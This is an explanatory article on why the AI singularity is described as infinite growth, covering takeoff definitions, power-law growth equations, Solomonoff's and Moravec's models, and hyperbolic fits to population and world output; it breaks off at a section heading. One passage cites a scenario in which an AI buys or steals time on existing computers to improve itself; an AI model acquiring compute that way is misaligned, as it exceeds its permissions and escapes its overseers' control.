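# Why the AI singularity is described as infinite growth, and the arguments for a fast takeoff

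## What people mean by the singularity and by a fast takeoff

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point at which machines more intelligent than people take over the work of improving technology, and change becomes too fast for people to follow or foresee. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function has no ordinary value, most familiarly because it grows without limit as it approaches that point. Popular accounts of AI often describe a similar curve, with machine intelligence or economic output bending upward until the line is vertical. Very few of the people who work with such curves think that anything real will become infinite. They disagree about whether AI will speed up its own development, by how much and over what period, and they use the same few terms for different answers.

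### How things grow

A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount every year. It grows exponentially when it gains the same percentage every year, as savings do at a fixed rate of interest, so it always takes the same time to double, called the doubling time. If the percentage keeps rising without limit, the growth is superexponential, and each doubling takes less time than the last. The table shows three quantities that all start at 1.

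| Year | Linear: adds 1 a year | Exponential: doubles every 2 years | Hyperbolic: each doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | 5.7 | 2 |
| 8 | 9 | 16 | 5 |
| 9 | 10 | 22.6 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 10.9 | 30.9 | 100 |
| 9.99 | 10.99 | 31.9 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 11 | 32 | no value |

In the last column the first doubling takes five years, the next two and a half, and the next one and a quarter. Infinitely many of these shrinking intervals add up to exactly ten years, so infinitely many doublings happen before year 10. (The formula is 10/(10 − t), where t is the year, which means dividing by zero at t = 10.) Year 10 is called a finite-time singularity because the quantity grows past every finite value before then. This column is the smallest of the three for most of the decade and is still not in the lead at year 8, although it overtakes both of the others before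 year 10.

Exponential growth has no singularity. It eventually passes any number, but it is finite on every date. In everyday speech, people call any steep growth "exponential", which obscures this difference. Some superexponential growth has no singularity either. A quantity that grows by 10 per cent in its first year, 20 in its second, 30 in its third and so on will eventually outgrow every exponential, but it is also finite on every date. Hyperbolic growth, by contrast, always ends in a singularity.

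### How the word left mathematics

The best-known early use of "singularity" for human history is in *John von Neumann*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as we know them. The passage is about technical change in general and does not mention intelligent machines. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose books brought the word to a mass audience, also uses it broadly, for change so rapid that it transforms human life.

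"Essential singularity" is a technical term from mathematics. Near an essential singularity, a function varies so wildly that it comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, rather than rising steadily to infinity as the table's last column does. One page later, Ulam describes von Neumann's habit of forecasting from his knowledge of history as "a sort of analytic continuation", which in mathematics means extending a function beyond the region where it is known. Analytic continuation cannot pass through a singular point. Ulam may only have been using mathematical terms loosely, but if he meant them at all strictly, he was describing a forecast that breaks down, which has little to do with infinity.

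Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction novelist, made the breakdown of forecasts the main idea. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he credited the word to von Neumann, though Ulam's sentence leaves open which of the two men chose it. Vinge used it to mean something different, which was essentially the creation of superhuman intelligence, whether by computers or by other routes such as closer links between people and machines. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. At that point, he wrote, "our models must be discarded", because minds greater than ours would be driving events. He reported that writers of technically careful science fiction already felt "an opaque wall across the future".

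A prediction horizon of that sort does not depend on a growth curve. Vinge distinguishes a mind that merely runs faster than ours from one that is deeper, and doubts that a thousand years of running a dog's mind at very high speed would produce any human insight. If a mind's depth is what makes it unpredictable to us, it would be unpredictable even if it took a century to build. Vinge also claims that superhuman intelligences would create still more intelligent ones, on ever shorter time scales. He calls this "an exponential runaway", although exponential growth has no mathematical singularity. Ever shorter intervals are closer to the table's last column, but even they reach a limit in finite time only if they shrink fast enough. Vinge did not work out which kind of growth he meant, and he didn't need to for his purposes.

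The remaining sense is the "intelligence explosion", a phrase the British mathematician I. J. Good used in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so smarter machines would design still smarter ones. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, observes that Good's idea had more to do with how the explosion begins than with its extent or the speed of its later phases. He was claiming that machines would go quickly from about human level to well beyond it. Infinite growth, which readers may picture as a vertical line on a graph, was a later addition to his idea, as it was to Ulam's and Vinge's.

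### What would be growing

The explosion depends on a feedback loop, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by academic economists, defines as a process whose outputs today become its inputs tomorrow. Better computer chips, for instance, run better software for designing chips. Most technologies have loops like this, as the paper points out, and AI has long had them without exploding. Growth depends on the loop's strength. If each advance makes the next one enough harder to find, growth slows despite the feedback. A loop of exactly the right strength produces exponential growth, and a stronger one produces a growth rate that keeps rising.

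In AI, the loop depends on research. Researchers collect or generate the data that a model learns from, design and code the learning methods, test ideas in experiments, train a large model with the ideas that worked, and then refine and test it. All of this uses computing power, or compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on final training runs, and the other 90 per cent on experiments.

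This work produces two kinds of advance, which Chan, Winter and colleagues describe in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Hardware advances bring more and better chips. Software advances improve the data, the algorithms, the code and the way researchers organise their work. Many software advances raise algorithmic efficiency, which is how much AI capability or AI labour a fixed amount of computing yields. By one simple measure in Cunningham and colleagues, the computing needed to train a model to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

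Software advances also feed back into AI research much faster than hardware advances. Chan and colleagues note that a company can use an improved AI system in its own research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years because it depends on factories and data centres. This is one of their two reasons for concentrating on software. The other is that AI systems appear to be quickly getting better at AI research, and so at producing software advances.

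### Takeoff and how to time it

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. People who argue over whether it will be fast or slow mostly use one of two measures, and the two measures time different things.

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long it takes to get from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A takeoff of three weeks fits none of these categories. The scale is also hard to apply because it requires deciding when a takeoff starts and ends, and AI Impacts, a research group, says the criteria for a takeoff having occurred are generally ambiguous.

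Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a more precise test. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The four years must end before that one year begins, since any year in which output doubled would also lie inside a four-year stretch in which it doubled. Even a slow takeoff would be very fast by ordinary standards. To double in four years, the world economy would have to grow by about 19 per cent a year, whereas an economy growing at 3 per cent a year takes about 23 years to double. The takeoff is slow only in that people would see some years of this growth before it became faster still.

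Bostrom measures how quickly capability rises and Christiano how quickly output does, so the same events can be slow by one measure and fast by the other. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes how this can happen. AI improves gradually, but it is such a small part of the economy that its growth doesn't show in total output until near the end. Suppose AI accounts for 1 per cent of world output and quadruples every year, while everything else grows at 3 per cent. World output then grows by 6 per cent in the first year, 14 in the second, 42 in the third and 113 in the fourth. It doubles within a single year before completing any four-year doubling, so this counts as fast by Christiano's test, even though the AI sector grows at a constant rate.

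The opposite mismatch is also possible. AI might far surpass human ability in a week and then be held back by the physical world. Chan and colleagues allow that even generally superhuman systems might not greatly speed up technology, because experiments, new supply chains and regulation take time. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues that output should not be used as a stand-in for takeoff speed, or at least not without a caveat. The objection seems right if the question is how capable the machines are. Christiano's measure is better suited to asking how much warning the rest of the world would get, but even then, as the invented case shows, a good deal of AI progress could happen while the economy stayed calm.

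### Two definitions of an intelligence explosion

In September 2026 two groups of researchers published papers on AI that improves AI, and they defined "intelligence explosion" differently. Cunningham and colleagues define it as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time (the last column of the table). Chan and colleagues, a group of 22 that includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, define it as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less.

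If AI progress became ten times as fast, stayed that way until several decades of advances had happened in a few years, and then stopped at some physical limit, Chan's group would clearly count it as an explosion. It would not meet the definition in Cunningham's paper, because nothing became infinite. If the table's hyperbolic curve were stretched so that its singularity lay 200 years away, it would meet Cunningham's definition from the first day. Yet its first doubling would take a century, and nobody would notice anything like an explosion for a very long time.

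Taken literally, the stricter definition can be met only in a model. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that real progress can't be infinite, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware can operate only so fast. Cunningham's group instead base their analysis on self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems are enough to keep AI progress accelerating with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. They derive and try to measure the condition for this acceleration, and add that it could be temporary. Chan and colleagues treat self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for a software-driven explosion as they define it, so the two papers are closer in substance than their definitions suggest.

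Writers still mix these senses. In their main text, Chan and colleagues say a result by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and others shows that fast enough automation of research could in principle trigger an intelligence explosion. They explain only in an endnote that the result gives conditions for growth to reach infinity in finite time. A reader who skips the endnote may think the result is about how many months or years an intelligence explosion would take.

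### Faster, very fast, infinite

People confuse three claims about AI progress: that it speeds up, that it becomes very fast, and that it becomes infinite. Even a small change would count as speeding up, such as algorithmic efficiency going from doubling every eight months to doubling every seven. How fast progress becomes depends on how much it accelerates before a bottleneck or physical limit stops the acceleration. Progress could also become very fast without continuing to accelerate, if it jumped once to a doubling every three weeks and stayed there. Infinite progress would require the acceleration to continue through every level of capability, with no limit anywhere.

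Infinite growth would require very fast growth first, but neither of the weaker claims implies infinite growth, and different evidence bears on each claim. A company's own records could show that its research sped up this year, but not, by themselves, how long that would last. No record of any length could show a quantity reaching infinity. Critics can rule out infinite growth by pointing out that the world has a finite number of chips, but this doesn't rule out ten years of progress happening in one.

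## How growth can reach infinity in finite time

Most of the curves that run to infinity by a definite date come from one short equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

A is whatever is growing, such as the speed of computers, the stock of knowledge or the size of an economy. The left-hand side is how fast A is rising at a given moment. The constant k on the right sets the pace, and the growth exponent p sets how strongly A affects its own growth. Once A has doubled, it rises twice as fast if p is 1 and four times as fast if p is 2. Economists have used equations of this form for decades, and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces several recent models of self-improving AI back to theirs.

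### Growth below, at and above an exponent of 1

The curves are easier to compare by their percentage growth rate, g, which is the speed divided by A. The equation then becomes g = kA^(p−1).

When p is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises. At p = 0, growth is linear, and at p = ½, A grows roughly as the square of time. Both curves keep rising forever, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

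When p is exactly 1, A drops out of the formula and the growth rate stays at k. This is exponential growth, which can still be explosive in the everyday sense. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gives the example of the first nuclear reactor, Enrico Fermi's pile of uranium and graphite in Chicago in 1942. The number of neutrons in the pile doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, growing about 16,000-fold before the physicists shut it down. By Yudkowsky's figures, a neutron multiplication factor less than 1 per cent higher would have raised k enough to double the neutrons every tenth of a second, with p still equal to 1.

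When p is above 1, the growth rate rises with A. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(p−1) and divides the time needed for the next doubling by the same factor. At p = 2, every doubling takes half as long as the last, as in the hyperbolic column of the table in the opening section. At p = 1.1, every doubling takes about 93 per cent as long as the last. Even with such mild acceleration, the total time is finite, because times that shrink by a fixed percentage always add up to a finite total. Here the total is about 15 times the length of the first doubling.

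In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), the roboticist Hans Moravec recalls that an exponent of 1 had produced exponential growth, and that he was surprised when changing it to 2 produced a singularity. He then tried exponents closer and closer to 1. The singularity moved further into the future each time, but it disappeared only when the exponent was exactly 1.

### The date of the infinity

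The time that A takes to climb a small step is the size of the step divided by the speed at that height. Ord adds up these times for every step from the starting level to infinity. For the power-law equation with p above 1, the sum comes to

time to infinity = 1/((p − 1)g0)

where g0 is the growth rate at the start. Suppose A is growing at 10 per cent a year, compounded continuously. If p is 2, the time to infinity is 1/(1 × 0.1), or 10 years. If p is 1.1, it is 1/(0.1 × 0.1), or 100 years. For something that starts at 3 per cent a year, which is closer to the world economy, the figures are about 33 and 333 years.

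The growth rate takes a simple path to that date. When A grows by 1 per cent, g grows by about p − 1 per cent, so the percentage growth rate of g is itself proportional to g. It follows that 1/g falls by exactly p − 1 every year. The doubling time that anyone would calculate from the current growth rate is about 0.69/g, so it also falls in a straight line. In the example with p = 2, it starts at 6.9 years, loses about 0.69 years with every year that passes, and hits zero in year 10. As a formula, the growth rate after t years is

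g = g0/(1 − (p − 1)g0t)

The growth rate has therefore only doubled halfway to the time when A becomes infinite, and it reaches ten times its starting value when nine-tenths of the time has passed. How much A has grown by then depends heavily on p. Since g is proportional to A^(p−1), a tenfold rise in the growth rate requires A to rise by a factor of 10^(1/(p−1)). The table gives the results for a quantity that starts out growing at 10 per cent a year.

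| p | Growth rate reaches 100 per cent a year | Rise in A by then | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | after 90 years | 10 billion times | after 100 years |
| 1.2 | after 45 years | 100,000 times | after 50 years |
| 1.5 | after 18 years | 100 times | after 20 years |
| 2 | after 9 years | 10 times | after 10 years |

Real quantities have limits, so the third column matters more than the last. Suppose A can improve a thousandfold before it reaches a physical limit. With p = 2, its growth rate also rises a thousandfold, which would look like an explosion. With p = 1.2, the growth rate rises only fourfold, from 10 to about 40 per cent a year, which would not look like an explosion even though A is still formally on course for infinity.

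### Why modellers get the infinity whether they want it or not

Within this family of curves, growth is exponential only if p is exactly 1, which Ord notes economists call a knife-edge. If p is 0.999, the growth rate falls towards zero, and if p is 1.001, the curve ends in a singularity, although a quantity growing at 10 per cent a year would take 10,000 years to get there. Any curve in the family that keeps accelerating must have p above 1, and so reaches infinity at a finite date. Other equations do produce curves that accelerate for ever and stay finite. Someone who expects AI progress to speed up and models it as a power law has therefore put a singularity into the model, without necessarily believing in one.

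Other modellers have chosen their equations to avoid infinite growth. The Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found that published economic models mostly seem to avoid explosive growth in this way. He quotes a 2007 economics paper that says a believable history of knowledge must not reach infinity at a finite date in the future or have been zero at a finite date in the past. Only exponential growth, where the exponent is exactly 1, meets both conditions. An exponent above 1 breaks the first, and an exponent below 1 breaks the second because the curve, traced backwards, reaches zero (twenty years ago, if p = ½ and growth is now 10 per cent a year).

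Sandberg objects that a simplified model doesn't need to hold for all time. An equation could describe the next few decades well even if something it leaves out becomes dominant before the singularity. His objection seems right, because the two conditions test the equation at dates for which nobody would use it and don't show whether growth is accelerating now.

### Faster computers that design faster computers

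The simplest AI version of the argument needs only Moore's Law, the long-running tendency of computing power to double about every two years. On an email list for futurists, the economist Robin Hanson had objected that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that each step would take longer than the last. In November 1996, Yudkowsky (1996) answered in a few lines of *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* that machines would not even have to get smarter, and would need only "recursive Moore's Law".

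Suppose chip designers take two years to double the speed of computers, and the designers are programs as capable as human researchers, running on the chips they design. After the first doubling, they think twice as fast. The next doubling still takes two subjective years, Yudkowsky's term for years as the designers experience them, but only one calendar year. The one after that takes six months, and the next takes three. Two years plus one year plus six months and so on add up to four years, at which point computing power is infinite.

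Each doubling of speed halves the time needed for the next one, so this process follows the power-law equation with p = 2, but in steps. If the designers benefited from every small improvement immediately, instead of waiting for the next full doubling, the speed would reach infinity in about 2.9 years.

Hanson (1996) replied the next day that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky had given no real argument that it would double every two subjective years. Another message in the thread addressed his first point: the story starts with computers that are already about as intelligent as people, and from there advances in speed alone would be enough.

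They were partly talking about different things. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI theorist Marcus Hutter later distinguished a speed explosion, in which minds run faster and faster without necessarily becoming more capable, from an intelligence explosion, in which the minds themselves improve. Yudkowsky's four-year scenario is a speed explosion. His programs, like Vinge's sped-up dog, might never have an idea that the original mind could not have had with enough time.

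For research that people already know how to do, though, extra speed could be very valuable. After ten doublings, the programs in the story run 1,024 times as fast as people and could do a 40-year career's worth of thinking in two weeks. They reach that speed after only twenty subjective years of work, about a day and a half before the four years are up, so the rest of the growth, from a thousandfold speed-up to infinity, has to happen in that day and a half.

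### Solomonoff's equations

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the mathematical theory of machine learning, had worked out a more careful version eleven years earlier. Ord attributes the sequence of two years, one year and six months to him, but *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) starts from a different pace and includes the money needed to buy the machines, which Yudkowsky left out.

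His model has two equations. The first is

dc/dt = Rx

where c is the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines together, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both are 1 at the start. R is the rate of spending on machine researchers. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has. The equation just multiplies the money by what the money buys.

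The second equation is about how fast computing gets cheaper:

d(ln x)/dt = ac

The left-hand side is the percentage growth rate of x, which Solomonoff makes proportional to the number of researchers. He sets the constant a to (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173, so that x doubles every four years when c is 1, as it was doing when he wrote. (He calls this constant A, but it is written a here to avoid confusion with the A in the power-law equation.) With twice as many researchers, x would double every two years.

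Dividing the second equation by the first gets rid of time and leaves dx/dc = ac/R. The solution is x = 1 + a(c² − 1)/(2R), so computing power per dollar rises with the square of the research community. Putting this back into the first equation gives

dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R

When c is large, the squared term dominates the others, so growth approximately follows a power law with p = 2. The community therefore becomes infinite in finite time for any positive rate of spending. Solomonoff gives the time for three rates, and solving the equation directly gives slightly shorter times.

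| Spending rate R | Solomonoff's time to infinity | Time by direct integration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 years | 4.5 years |
| 0.1 | 11.11 years | 11.0 years |
| 0.01 | 21.51 years | 21.4 years |

The differences are too small to matter. The budget also has surprisingly little effect, since cutting it to a hundredth makes the wait less than five times as long. Computing gets cheaper regardless of the budget as long as the human researchers keep working, so even a tiny budget is eventually enough to buy the machines needed to start the feedback.

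Solomonoff also estimated dates. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, his stand-in for the computer science community, would therefore have cost $100 billion. If the price halved every four years, it would fall about a thousandfold in forty years, to $100 million. Spending $10 million a year from then on would make R 0.1, and growth would reach infinity about 11 years later. This assumes that researchers would have learned by then how to make machines think. He thought they needed a general theory of problem-solving, which he estimated would take 1 to 50 years to develop.

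He did not believe growth would actually become infinite. Infinities like this in science, he wrote, usually "indicate a breakdown of the validity of the equations". He thought the weak point was the assumption that the cost of computing would keep falling. Past falls had depended on a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes through transistors to integrated circuits. He could see several more on the horizon, enough to cut the cost by a few more factors of ten, but beyond those he had only faith based on past performance. He guessed instead that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. To convey what this would mean, he imagined a century's worth of inventions, from the aeroplane to the laser, arriving in a single year.

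Solomonoff's guess of a hundredfold increase, rather than an infinite one, still depends on the falling cost of computing nearly as much as the infinity does. With R at 0.1, the equations have the community doubling after 5.3 years, reaching ten times its original size after 9.8 years and a hundred times after 10.9, only six weeks before it becomes infinite. Computing is by then about 8,700 times as cheap as at the start, a fall that would take 52 years at the ordinary rate of one halving every four years.

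In this model, the amount of research capacity grows but its quality doesn't, so Ord's term "labour explosion" fits better than "intelligence explosion". Solomonoff partly recognised this in an afterthought. He argued that the parts of one large machine can share everything they know in full detail, whereas scientists have to talk to each other, so a machine with n times the capacity should do much more than n times the research. He also suspected that he had underestimated the cost of brain-equivalent hardware by a factor of 3 to 10, and thought the two corrections might roughly cancel out.

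### How little feedback is enough

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), Moravec leaves out money and asks how strong the feedback must be to produce a singularity. He first assumes that every addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers by a fixed factor. Human researchers who add to knowledge at a steady pace then produce the ordinary Moore's Law. If computers do all the research instead, at a rate proportional to their speed, the result is a singularity.

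Moravec thought it most realistic to add the contributions of people and computers together, so that people keep working at a steady pace while computers gradually overtake them. This model also leads to a singularity, but for a long time growth stays close to the ordinary exponential trend. Suppose that people working alone would double the speed of computers every two years. Nine years before the singularity, computers are only about 5 per cent faster than they would be on that trend. Three years before, they are 55 per cent faster, and one year before, they are more than three times as fast. If the model were right, a smooth record of exponential progress would be weak evidence that no singularity was coming.

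Moravec called his starting assumption "surely too optimistic". Advances multiply one another only if they are independent, for example when one halves the computation a task requires and another doubles the number of circuits on a chip. But much new knowledge makes older knowledge obsolete or dilutes its effect, and searching through a growing stock of knowledge takes more computation. So he weakened the link between knowledge and speed to see when the singularity would disappear.

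The singularity remained when he made speed rise much more slowly than exponentially with knowledge, including as its square. It disappeared when speed was merely proportional to knowledge, which gives exponential growth. In the squared case, each computer's speed and the number of computers are both proportional to knowledge. Either alone would give exponential growth, but together they make the world's total computing power proportional to the square of knowledge.

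Ord, in his account of Moravec's work, states the same condition in terms of generations of machines. If the first generation takes two years to design its successor, and the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, the design times are two years, six months, under three months and so on, which add up to about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the times are two years, one year, eight months, six months and so on. These also shrink towards zero, but so slowly that their sum grows without limit. The argument therefore requires much less than steady doubling, only that speed grow somewhat faster than linearly with each generation.

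In an exchange with Moravec and Vinge that Sandberg describes, Ray Kurzweil said he found it difficult to justify, on theoretical grounds, why knowledge would grow at a rate proportional to its size raised to a power above 1. Moravec's two multiplied effects are one possible justification, but they require that the extra computers can be supplied and that a given amount of computing keeps producing the same amount of new knowledge, however much is already known.

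### What chips have needed so far

The record of the chip industry counts against both of those requirements. As Ord points out, sustaining Moore's Law has taken more and more researchers, and it has also taken more and more capital. Yudkowsky's four years assume that every doubling takes two subjective years of work by the same number of researchers. If each doubling instead takes one and a half times as much work as the one before, while the researchers become twice as fast, each takes three-quarters as long as the last and growth reaches infinity after eight years. If each doubling takes twice as much work, each takes two years and growth is only exponential. If the work triples, progress slows down. Hanson raised this kind of objection in 1996, and the replies about speed did not answer it, because being faster helps only if the work grows more slowly than the speed does.

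Manufacturing time is a separate difficulty. The eleventh doubling in Yudkowsky's story takes 17 hours, in which the programs must design a new generation of chips, have it manufactured and move themselves onto it. Faster thinking doesn't speed up physical processes such as the setting of concrete, and any fixed minimum time per generation rules out infinite growth in finite time. Solomonoff's model also leaves out manufacturing time, since his machines appear as soon as somebody pays for them.

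Yudkowsky's 2013 paper on intelligence explosions describes a fast scenario in which an AI rewrites its own software, or buys or steals time on existing computers, so that it can improve "without the need to build new chip factories first". Chan and colleagues also stress that improving software avoids the wait for construction. However, each improvement could still take more research than the last.

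## The historical record of population and economic growth

In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his University of Illinois colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a paper in *Science* that fitted a curve to the human population. The paper's title, "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", gave the date on which their formula predicted an infinite population. The curve was similar to the one in Solomonoff's equations for machine researchers, which he wrote 25 years later. Economists have since fitted related curves to world output. Some researchers now argue that these curves show what AI could do to growth, because AI could restart the process that once kept growth accelerating.

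### The doomsday equation

Models of animal populations usually assume that crowding slows growth, since more animals compete for the same food and space. Von Foerster's group suggested that people might be different. People can communicate, so they can cooperate until the whole population acts like a single player in a game against nature. A larger population would then be better protected and better supplied, and would grow at a higher percentage rate. They assumed that the growth rate is proportional to N^(1/k), where N is the number of people and k is a constant to be estimated from the data. The solution is

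N = K/(t0 − t)^k

where t is the year and t0 is the year of infinite population. The group collected 24 estimates of world population, going back to the time of Christ, and left out any that seemed merely to copy one another. The best fit had K at 179 billion, k at 0.99 and t0 at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The estimates typically differed from the formula by about 7 per cent. Because k is so close to 1, the formula amounts to dividing 179 billion by the number of years left. In the terms of the last section, the growth exponent p is about 2.

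The margin of 5.5 years was too wide to identify a particular day. The decimal .87 falls in mid-November, but 13 November was also von Foerster's birthday, and Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, calls the choice of day a joke. Time (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe the population would become infinite and used the idea to warn that any population growing at an accelerating rate is headed for trouble. His group thought technology would keep everyone fed, but that our great-great-grandchildren would "be squeezed to death". They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a set of policies such as heavy taxes on large families, to hold the population steady.

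The day has now passed, and about 8.3 billion people are alive, according to RedState's *Scientist in 1960 Said the World Would End Nov. 13, 2026* (2026) and TVOvermind's *Physicist Predicted In 1960 That Humanity Would Overwhelm Earth By 2026*. The table compares the formula with actual population. The population figures up to 1990 are those the economist Michael Kremer collected in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), and the 2023 figure is Yakovenko's.

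| Date | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Mid-1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Mid-1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Mid-1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| Mid-2023 | 54 | 8.1 |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 |

For three decades the formula's forecasts were slightly too low. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 article in *Science*, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Growth had stopped accelerating well before then. It peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968, when the formula's rate was only about 1.7 per cent. The real rate then fell while the formula's kept rising, and the formula's was higher from the mid-1970s. The population itself stayed above the formula's forecast until about 1993, when it began to fall behind, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). By mid-2023 the formula's growth rate was 29 per cent a year.

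Growth stopped accelerating because people had fewer children. As Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains, the earlier growth had come from medicine, hygiene and food production keeping more children alive, rather than from parents having more of them. As fewer children died, families became smaller, especially where contraception and city life spread. Demographers call this the demographic transition. The global birth rate is now slightly under half its 1960 level, about the cut that von Foerster's group said would stabilise the population. But people also live longer now, and the United Nations expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

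### More people, more ideas

Kremer gave a more specific reason why a larger population should grow faster. An idea costs the same to invent however many people go on to use it. A larger population has more potential inventors, and everyone can benefit from what each of them discovers. If every person is equally likely to invent something, technology, A, improves at a percentage rate proportional to population:

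growth rate of A = cN

where c measures how inventive each person is. Kremer combined this with an assumption from the economist Thomas Malthus, that people multiply until their income falls back to a bare subsistence level. With a fixed amount of land, output in his model is AN^α, where α is below 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Income per person is therefore AN^(α−1). If this always returns to the same level, population must grow 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. Putting the two assumptions together gives

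growth rate of N = cN/(1 − α)

This is again the power-law equation with p equal to 2.

Growth can accelerate to infinity even if ideas become harder to find. Suppose each person adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, so the same effort produces a shrinking percentage gain. Kremer takes 1 − α to be about a third, so technology that is 1 per cent better supports about 3 per cent more people. The population's growth rate is then proportional to N^(2/3), and p is 5/3. Growth still accelerates to infinity because better technology adds people quickly enough to make up for the harder research.

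Kremer checked the model against population estimates going back to 1,000,000 BC. Annual population growth was less than 0.00073 per cent between 200,000 BC and 10,000 BC, 0.037 per cent from then to the year 1, 0.073 per cent from the year 1 to 1600, and about 2 per cent in the 1960s. For most of this history the growth rate was roughly proportional to population, as the model predicts. But this correlation can't show that the larger population caused the faster growth, since something else might have been speeding up technology.

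His second test addresses this problem. At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, rising seas almost completely cut off contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. If these regions started with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more inventors and should have advanced faster. If technology was speeding up for reasons unrelated to population, a region's size should have made no difference. Kremer compared the regions as they were around 1500, just after Columbus's voyage, and calculated what his model would predict with c chosen to match the Old World.

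| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Kremer's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (matched) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

Kremer judged that the larger a region's land area, the more advanced its technology. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, while Tasmania lacked even the boomerangs and spear-throwers of mainland Australia. The people of Flinders Island had died out. If land area made no difference, the chance of the four inhabited regions falling in this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

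This is some of the best evidence that population mattered, but it comes from only five places. Larger regions also tend to have more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could produce the same order. The model correctly predicts that the small regions would hardly grow, but its figure for the Americas is less than a sixth of the actual figure. Kremer suggested several possible reasons, including differences in land quality and flaws in his simple equation for research.

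He did not expect population to become infinite. In a fuller version of the model, population takes time to catch up with technology, so incomes gradually rise. Richer parents eventually have fewer children, and this demographic transition ends the acceleration.

### Output as a random process

Growth in world output has not slowed as much as population growth. David Roodman (2020) notes in an essay for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy that output doubled between 2000 and 2019. He fitted a growth process to estimates of output since 10,000 BC. The series begins with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, a total of $1.6 billion in 1990 prices, and ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019.

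Roodman's main addition was chance. In his model, the growth rate tends to rise with output, but random shocks, such as plagues or lucky inventions, constantly push output up or down, and each shock affects all later growth. He simulated 10,000 histories starting from the Stone Age economy, and half reached infinite output by 1527. In a smaller set of twenty, one had reached it by 3000 BC and some still hadn't by AD 5000.

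When the model started from 2019 instead, the median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years on either side. In the model, the chance that output would never become infinite was 1 in 10^69. Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. However, the fitted growth exponent was about 1.55, and with an exponent that far above 1, the random shocks mostly changed when output became infinite.

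These odds apply only if the model is right, and Roodman found signs that it is not. He fitted it to the data up to a given date, simulated what would come next, and compared the simulations with actual output. Output was at the 95th percentile of the simulations in 1820 and above the 90th in 1870 and 1913, which suggests that nineteenth-century growth broke with the earlier pattern. Since 1990 output has repeatedly been low in the simulated range. The smooth curve he drew towards 2047 implies growth of nearly 9 per cent a year by late 2026, about three times the usual rate of recent decades.

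Roodman also showed that the curve has a basis in standard economics. In many textbook models, technology improves at a constant rate that the economy doesn't affect, which keeps growth steady. Roodman instead let the economy invest in technology as it does in everything else. Suppose labour, machines, skills, technology and output all start at 1. In the first generation, investment doubles the four inputs. Doubling everything except technology doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. Investment is then four times as large, so each input rises from 2 to 6 and output rises from 4 to 36. In the next generation, output reaches 1,764. But when he added natural resources that production uses up, the same kind of model produced an explosion followed by a collapse.

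### A few separate phases

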